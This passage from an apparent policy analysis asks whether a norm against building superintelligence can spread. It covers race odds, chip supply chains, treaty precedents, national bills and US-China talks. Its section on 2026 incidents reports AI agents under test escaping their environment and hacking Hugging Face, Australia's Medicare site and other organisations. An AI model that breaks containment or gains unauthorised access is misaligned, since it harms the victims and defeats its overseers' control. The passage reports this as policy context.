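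But once both leaders have stopped, the eight others account for all the remaining danger, and the danger they pose could grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms are likely, in the long run, to let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If 190 states each had a 1 per cent chance of building it, there would be only about a 15 per cent chance that none did, even with both leaders inside the ban. MIRI agrees that algorithms could erode the advantage of controlling chips, but expects that a rogue state with few chips would need many years to build superintelligence. These views are closer than they seem, because the ban might have to last for decades.

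A long ban also has more chances to fail. If the chance that somebody builds superintelligence were only 2 per cent a year, the chance that nobody builds it in 25 years would be about 60 per cent.

### When the chances are linked

The calculation assumes that one state's chance of building superintelligence is independent of another's, which is unlikely to be true of two leaders racing each other. Much of the uncertainty is about the technology, so it affects both of them. Suppose each leader's 50 per cent chance reflects only doubt about whether superintelligence can be built in the period, and both will build it if it can. Leaving the eight other states aside, the chance that neither leader builds it is then 50 per cent instead of 25. If one leader dropped out, the chance would still be 50 per cent, because the other would succeed in the same circumstances.

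One leader's exit can also change how hard the other tries. If the second leader was racing mainly out of fear and now relaxes, its chance of building might fall from 50 to 30 per cent. With the eight others still outside the ban, the chance that nobody builds would then be 65 per cent, up from the 46 per cent in the table. If the second leader instead sees an opening and speeds up, its chance of building might rise to 75 per cent. The chance that nobody builds would then be back at 23 per cent, and the first leader would have given up its position without improving the odds. In this example, restraint by one leader helps only if the rival's chance of building stays below 75 per cent.

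That is a fairly high bar, so the calculation favors an early mover more than one might expect. But it covers only whether anybody builds superintelligence. A government may care just as much about who builds it, and in all of these cases, if it holds back, its rival is the most likely to build it.

### The critical states for AI

The United States and China are clearly critical states for superintelligence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) singles them out among the leading AI powers. But a halt by these two alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years. Development could continue in Britain, for example, where Google DeepMind is based.

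Other states are critical because they can stop someone else from building. According to MIRI, the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors in a couple of plants. It needs machines that etch circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step, but MIRI judges its progress slow.

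If all these countries joined a ban along with China, an outsider could hardly build modern AI chips, and its existing ones would wear out or become obsolete. Countries that already host many chips also matter, because a developer could rent computing power there. The usual ways of counting support do little to identify this small group. Taiwan may be the most important supplier, but a tally of UN votes would leave it out because it isn't a member of the United Nations. Including it in an agreement led by Beijing and Washington would also be awkward.

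Suppliers have the most power over small countries. Suppliers would find it much harder to use that power against the United States, because they depend on it themselves. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. Nvidia and the largest buyers of its chips are American. The Dutch government could slow American chipmakers down by barring ASML from serving them, but it could expect severe retaliation.

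### Raising the cost of staying out

Diplomats negotiating the 1987 Montreal Protocol faced a related problem. The treaty restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and selling them to members, and factories might have moved there. The treaty therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it was obeying the treaty's limits anyway.

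The drafters also gave more weight to countries that consumed more of the restricted chemicals. The protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, but those countries had to account for at least two thirds of world consumption. A treaty on superintelligence could set a similar condition based on shares of advanced AI chips, so that small states could not bring it into force by themselves, however many ratified it.

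Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions did much to make the Montreal Protocol work. A country deciding whether to join compares what it would save by staying out with the trade it would lose. When there are few members, it would lose little trade and may be better off outside. Each new member increases that loss, until joining is the better choice even for a government that doesn't care about the ozone layer. This tipping point depends on trade rather than on other countries' approval.

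Members also need a reason to carry out the threat, since cutting off trade hurts them too. With CFCs, they had a reason because letting the imports in would have moved production abroad and undone their own cuts. Rich countries added an inducement in 1990 by agreeing to pay poorer members' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

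MIRI's plan has similar parts. Members would control chip exports and ban imports of AI services from outsiders, partly because companies that ignored the safety rules could otherwise undercut those that followed them. Members could use the coalition's monitored computing clusters for permitted work. Wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. If the United States and China founded the coalition, as MIRI hopes, few other governments would have much reason to refuse to join.

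Ozone was a far easier case in one respect. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because skin cancer was so costly and substitutes were on the way. Joining meant giving up almost no strategic advantage. In the threshold example, ten states had a net loss of 3 from restraint, which social pressure of 1 could not overcome. If all the others had joined, and trade losses grew with membership as social pressure did, full exclusion from trade would have to hurt those ten a little more than twice as much as complete social isolation to make them join. It might hurt a medium-sized trading nation that much. But a government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and invulnerable could decide to put up with the losses for a few years.

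### A coalition of middle powers

MIRI's plan works best if both superpowers join from the start. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that could begin without either. Middle powers individually lack the means to win the race or stop it. If they don't act together, the proposal argues, many will end up making a "Vassal's Wager", allying themselves with a superpower and hoping that it keeps control of its AI and respects their sovereignty after it wins.

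Members of the proposed coalition would accept monitoring of their own AI work under rules like those in the MIRI draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. An outsider that pursued more dangerous research would face progressively harsher measures, from tighter export controls and targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix these penalties in advance and all members would impose them together, so outsiders would know what to expect and any retaliation would fall on the whole group instead of one exposed country. In an extreme case, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

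The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, no signatory would have to provoke a superpower or make large sacrifices while the group had too little leverage. The population requirement is harder for rich democracies to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together would easily meet the economic requirement, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries to join, and India voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

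As the coalition grew, membership would become more valuable and exclusion more harmful, much as in Barrett's analysis. The hope is that the superpowers' rivalry would eventually help the coalition, because either one could badly damage the other's position by joining, which would leave the last holdout cut off from almost everyone.

Before that point, a superpower could tempt any member out of the coalition with a private deal like those that brought reluctant states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted such a deal. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and gave up some technological independence for privileged access to American AI. Chatham House regards this as a strategic choice made from strength. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI, keep other forms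 of leverage such as factories and nuclear deterrents, and then make sure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. A government that thinks it can get good terms this way has less reason to join an embargo.

The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends working patiently to draw both superpowers into cooperation, because their actions disproportionately affect the danger. This would put little burden on middle powers, but it leaves the final decision with Washington and Beijing.

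The self-defence provision is the most dangerous part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disputed how far that covers attacks that haven't happened yet. Treating the training of an AI model as grounds for self-defence would stretch the idea much further. The countries most likely to be targeted also have nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start the kind of war the coalition exists to prevent, and a threat that members would be afraid to carry out may not deter anyone.

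By its own account, the proposal depends on acting early. If the superpowers come to believe that superintelligence is within reach, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete isolation may not stop them. The coalition would therefore be strongest while the danger still seemed remote, which is also when voters would be least willing to accept the economic harm of an embargo.

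### Whether this would still be a norm cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink count material sanctions and incentives as means of socialization, so the plan can use trade pressure and still fit their model. Whether it does fit depends on governments coming to share the standard. At least at first, the plan mostly coerces the superpowers. A superpower that stopped building only because of an embargo would not share the standard, and might continue in secret.

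A country can be forced to give up a practice before its people come to see it as wrong. In 1850 British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil, whose government had tolerated the trade for years, soon passed an effective law against it. Few Brazilians now think the British navy took a legitimate business away from them. But Britain had the strongest navy in the world, while the middle powers would be trying to coerce countries much stronger than themselves. Brazil's rulers also could not hope to gain a decisive advantage over Britain by holding out a little longer.

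The norm would matter more inside the coalition. An embargo on the United States or China would raise prices and destroy jobs in every country that took part, and any member could avoid much of this harm by leaving. Governments that had joined only because they expected the embargo to succeed would probably leave at the first sign that it was failing. Those whose citizens thought it wrong to build superintelligence, or to help anyone else build it, might stay long enough for the embargo to work.

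## How far a norm against superintelligence has spread

An embargo on the superpowers would probably last longer if people in the countries imposing it thought it wrong to build superintelligence. Campaigners have been trying to spread that view. By December 2026 they had allies in several legislatures and a ban in one American city, but no national government appears to have banned superintelligence or publicly endorsed a ban.

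### The campaigners and their platforms

The October 2025 statement attracted people who agree on little else. Its early signatories included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed. By the end of 2025 the statement had more than 100,000 signatures, but none from the heads of the leading AI companies.

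A month earlier, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa had presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, with support from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do or be used for, and let them choose the red lines. A few weeks before that deadline, no worldwide agreement is in sight. A deadline helped the landmine campaign because Canada's foreign minister set it himself and offered to host the signing. No government has made a similar offer for AI.

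ControlAI, a British non-profit, concentrates on legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had supported its statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The statement asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is much less than a ban. In 2026, ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

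### What the polls asked

Many people say they would accept a ban, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its October statement, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because that figure combines both positions, it is better evidence of support for the institute's conditional prohibition than for a permanent one. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI in early 2025 found 60 per cent in favour of outlawing smarter-than-human AI.

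The American survey didn't include a question about what the United States should do if China kept developing superintelligence. In the surveys on nuclear weapons, Americans' support for restraint fell as researchers described greater disadvantages to it, and support for a ban on superintelligence might well fall too.

American voters have acted against data centres more than against superintelligence. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that local communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. They could be useful allies for opponents of superintelligence, because building it with present methods would require enormous data centres. But voters can oppose a local data centre without adopting a norm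 against superintelligence, and they may be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that somebody could use to develop superintelligence.

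Three days later, ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They make up roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, fewer than had supported ControlAI's earlier call for regulation. The comparison is rough because the earlier campaign had more time to collect names, but a stronger demand would normally attract less support.

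The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for November 13. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further. Des Browne and Philip Hunt want Britain to be an early mover on superintelligence but have yet to persuade their own party's government.

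### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train until the department was fully staffed and had made safety rules. After that, companies that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

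The pause would begin at once, whatever other countries did. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against development abroad, but the pause wouldn't depend on the success of either. The pause would make the United States an early mover, exposed to the rapid Chinese catch-up that Scher and colleagues expect. The bill's threshold is also ten times higher than the cap they propose for a worldwide ban, so some work their agreement would forbid could continue during the pause.

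Some people who build AI support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. They could help in the way Adler's arms control experts did, because legislators can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and both versions were still in committee after the November elections. Democrats won both chambers, according to Landes. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, then called for a ban to be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Bills lapse when a Congress ends, but Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January, according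 to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

A Democratic majority could give the bill hearings and perhaps a vote. But its sponsors come from the party's progressive wing, and it isn't clear how many other Democrats would support it. President Trump could also veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Unless he changes his mind, a federal ban before 2029 is very unlikely.

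The British and American bills define superintelligence differently. Sobel's British bill covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or subvert the human authorities. The American bill covers AI that outperforms people in most cognitive domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both bills, like the draft treaties, also restrict precursors to superintelligence, because nobody could safely test for the ability to overthrow a government.

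### One city

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, has gone further than any national legislature. It passed a resolution against research on artificial general intelligence in the summer of 2026 and later adopted an ordinance banning AI that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself autonomously. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, accepts that the city can't enforce it yet, because experts disagree about where the threshold is. The council had already removed possible fines for users and a requirement that 95 per cent of eligible voters approve any repeal.

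In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, said the ordinance was well intentioned but pointless. He compared it to banning drugs that are "too strong" without saying how strong that is. Rollo replied that enforcement was never the main aim. He hopes hundreds of cities will pass similar laws and force state and national politicians to take the danger seriously.

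His plan has a precedent. In the early 1980s many New Zealand councils declared their areas nuclear-free, and by the 1984 election more than half the population lived in one. Parliament banned nuclear weapons from the country in 1987, even though the United States had already withdrawn its security guarantee over the policy. But New Zealand had no nuclear weapons to give up. Local governments in Britain and the United States made similar declarations, and both countries kept their arsenals. Hundreds of cities might therefore persuade a government to ban superintelligence if it wasn't going to build it anyway, but Bloomington is in the United States, which leads the field.

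### What leaders endorsed at the United Nations

In September 2026, as the UN General Assembly opened, the Future of Life Institute announced that world leaders had called for reining in the race to superintelligence. In the institute's *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) counts 22 countries as supporting a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The published text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories, but one is the president of the European Commission and two are from Finland, so they represent 20 countries, about a tenth of the UN's members.

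The leaders did not endorse a ban, and their declaration never mentions superintelligence. It calls on companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the declaration does not explicitly call for a slowdown.

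The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the Netherlands. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came closest to asking for restraint when he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, but this falls short of a prohibition.

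Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' concern and said countries needed practical measures. He asked for licensing, legal liability for companies and their executives, and the exclusion of companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He did not list a ban on superintelligence itself. His demands are easier to put into law than a ban, and stopping recursive self-improvement might achieve much of what a ban is meant to achieve. But when even the norm's main promoter asks for something else, a government can respond to the campaign without considering a prohibition.

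Six governments went a little further on November 9. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain agreed with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to establish a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control. But the signatories began by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI and making it widely available. Yoshua Bengio, one of the first signatories of the October 2025 statement, signed the declaration for his organisation LawZero. Supporting better testing is consistent with supporting a ban, but governments have so far accepted only the testing.

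Legislators often go further than their governments on this issue. Some Canadian legislators have campaigned against superintelligence, while their prime minister has signed both declarations but has not endorsed a ban. In Australia, the independent MP Andrew Gee introduced a bill in September that would require shutdown mechanisms in some advanced systems and halt construction of new AI data centres, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*. The bill, which has not yet been debated further, would not prohibit superintelligence.

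The September declaration could still help campaigners later, because most norms need a treaty or an international organisation's rules to spread widely. An institution that could verify what AI companies were doing and convene governments when capabilities crossed a threshold would be a good place to negotiate a ban.

### Washington and Beijing

Neither of the two leading AI powers has accepted the aim of a ban. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. China regularly calls for international cooperation on AI safety, but it is also trying to spread AI through its economy and catch up in chips.

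The two governments have started talking, however. In late September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Before the leaders met again, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

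Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" could also hurt the campaign. He has said that he is proud the United States leads the world in superintelligence and that the technology is "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If the word comes to mean any AI, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound like a proposal to ban chatbots and medical software, and campaigners would have to define the word before they could argue for a ban.

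Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. This may have been the exchange due by November, since Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Neither government appears to have announced a separate formal session. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

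China's account was also general. In it, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control.

The military promise extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise requires a country to slow its AI development. Bessent said the new agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reported that a new American rule restricting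 China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the summit.

The talks may still matter in the long run. The Soviet Union took five years to accept limits on missile defences. A channel for reporting incidents would give American and Chinese officials a reason to compare evidence about loss of control, the evidence most likely to persuade either side that superintelligence would endanger its builder. But Bessent also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and an official who thinks this way can take every new danger as a reason to go faster.

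### Pacing as an alternative

"Pacing" is the ban's closest rival because its supporters share many of the campaigners' fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support.

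Both pacing and the October 2025 statement would eventually allow superintelligence. The statement would stop development until scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas pacing would let it continue more slowly unless somebody showed that it was too dangerous. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described gradually raising the limits on AI's intelligence as safety methods improve. This gives most of the decision-making power to whoever judges those methods, which at present is mainly the companies.

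Adopters give up far less under pacing than they would under a ban. Companies that slow down together keep their ranking, their customers and the prospect of superintelligence, and governments keep the economic growth they expect from AI. If the size of that sacrifice determines which norms spread, pacing should win more support than prohibition, and so far it has. Companies have been ready to endorse it, and its main measures, testing and outside evaluation, appear in both of the autumn declarations.

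Pacing might make a later ban easier. Inspectors who had worked inside the companies would know how to monitor a ban, and governments might get used to overruling developers. Governments tightened the rules on landmines in 1996, and campaigners still won a complete ban the next year.

But a moderate measure can also remove the pressure for a stronger one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout decreased, the public lost much of its interest, and the superpowers went on testing underground for almost three decades. States did not complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Pacing could likewise weaken the campaign against superintelligence if it ended the embarrassing incidents without stopping the work that might lead to disaster.

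### Competition as a duty

Supporters of national competition also argue on moral grounds that a responsible government must keep its country ahead, because otherwise an authoritarian rival will control the most powerful technology in history. Finnemore and Sikkink would recognise this as a norm, since it defines what a good government does, and supporters praise governments that do it.

Government policy and political donations support the norm of competition. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models, though it includes some national security measures, according to The Standard. Leading the Future, a political fund started in 2025, supports candidates who oppose strict AI regulation and warns that such regulation would help China. It began with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz,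 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Brockman gave as an individual, but his donation means that OpenAI's two best-known executives have supported rival norms.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the demands in the October 2025 statement were too vague for anyone to turn into policy. The 2026 bills partly answer that objection because they contain thresholds, institutions and penalties. But more precise proposals also make it easier for opponents to point out a ban's drawbacks.

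By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, which looks at how officials justify their actions, a norm against superintelligence doesn't yet exist among the states that matter most. American officials once felt they had to make excuses for their landmines in Korea, whereas Trump boasts of leading in superintelligence and makes no excuse for building it. Even allowing for his loose use of the word, nothing suggests that his government is ashamed of trying to build AI that greatly outperforms humans.

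Company leaders have begun to justify themselves more than governments have. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. He called for AI that gives people more power over their own lives. Wang evidently thinks that building superintelligence needs a defence, which is an early sign that the campaigners' framing has reached the industry, though it hasn't led Meta to stop.

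### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. On September 24 the Australian government announced that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

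These incidents probably explain much of the political activity that autumn. Sobel introduced his bill less than two months after the news about Hugging Face, and Sanders followed two weeks later. The leaders' declaration cites AI systems that had circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Warnings from insiders added to the alarm. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

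The incidents gave campaigners a simple story they had lacked, in which a developer lost control and identifiable victims suffered. But the damage was ordinary computer crime, and most governments concluded that companies should test more carefully and report their failures. That conclusion is consistent with the facts, since Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left the test systems connected to the internet, and a company can fix that without giving up the pursuit of superintelligence.

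Chatham House has suggested that a crisis could do what slow persuasion hasn't. Two nuclear crises support this up to a point. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had completed a treaty requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. Negotiators can evidently work quickly after a scare, but these agreements required the signatories to give up little. The superpowers kept their missiles, and most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors. The American and Chinese plan for an incident channel after the Hugging Face attack fits the same pattern.

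A worse crisis might produce a stronger response. If AI killed thousands of people and the evidence clearly showed that its developers had lost control of it, many governments could decide at about the same time that the danger of superintelligence outweighed its potential benefits. This would not be a norm cascade, because they would be reacting to the disaster more than to each other, but one might follow among governments that were still unsure.

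A crisis could also speed up the race. If Washington blamed an AI attack on China, it would probably want better AI for its own defence. Finland and its neighbours left the landmine ban in response to a frightening security situation. The effect of a crisis would depend largely on whether governments saw it as an accident that could happen to anyone or as an attack by an enemy. Campaigners can prepare for an accident by having a treaty text ready and allies in office, as Aiken did before Kennedy's election. But they can't control who gets blamed, and a disaster severe enough to convince everyone might come too late for them to prevent another.

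### The norm's place in the life cycle

The prohibition on superintelligence is still in norm emergence, the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model. It has active norm entrepreneurs and the support of some legislators, but no norm leader. No state has adopted it, and the model's tipping point is roughly a third of the world's states, or about 64. The norm of human oversight of AI is a little further along, with twenty governments behind the September declaration and spoken support from Trump and Xi, but it requires much less of governments.

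The campaign has no adopters after fourteen months, but that doesn't mean it has failed. Belgium became the first country to ban antipersonnel mines in 1995, three years after campaigners founded their coalition, and 122 states signed a treaty banning them less than three years later. Campaigners against superintelligence may have less time, and governments have more to lose by agreeing with them.

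The first norm leader could be one of the five governments that signed both the September declaration and the Paris one: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. None of them is likely to build superintelligence soon, so each could ban it at home without giving up much military power. Because chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML, the Netherlands would add the most to the campaign but would also face the most American pressure to stay out.
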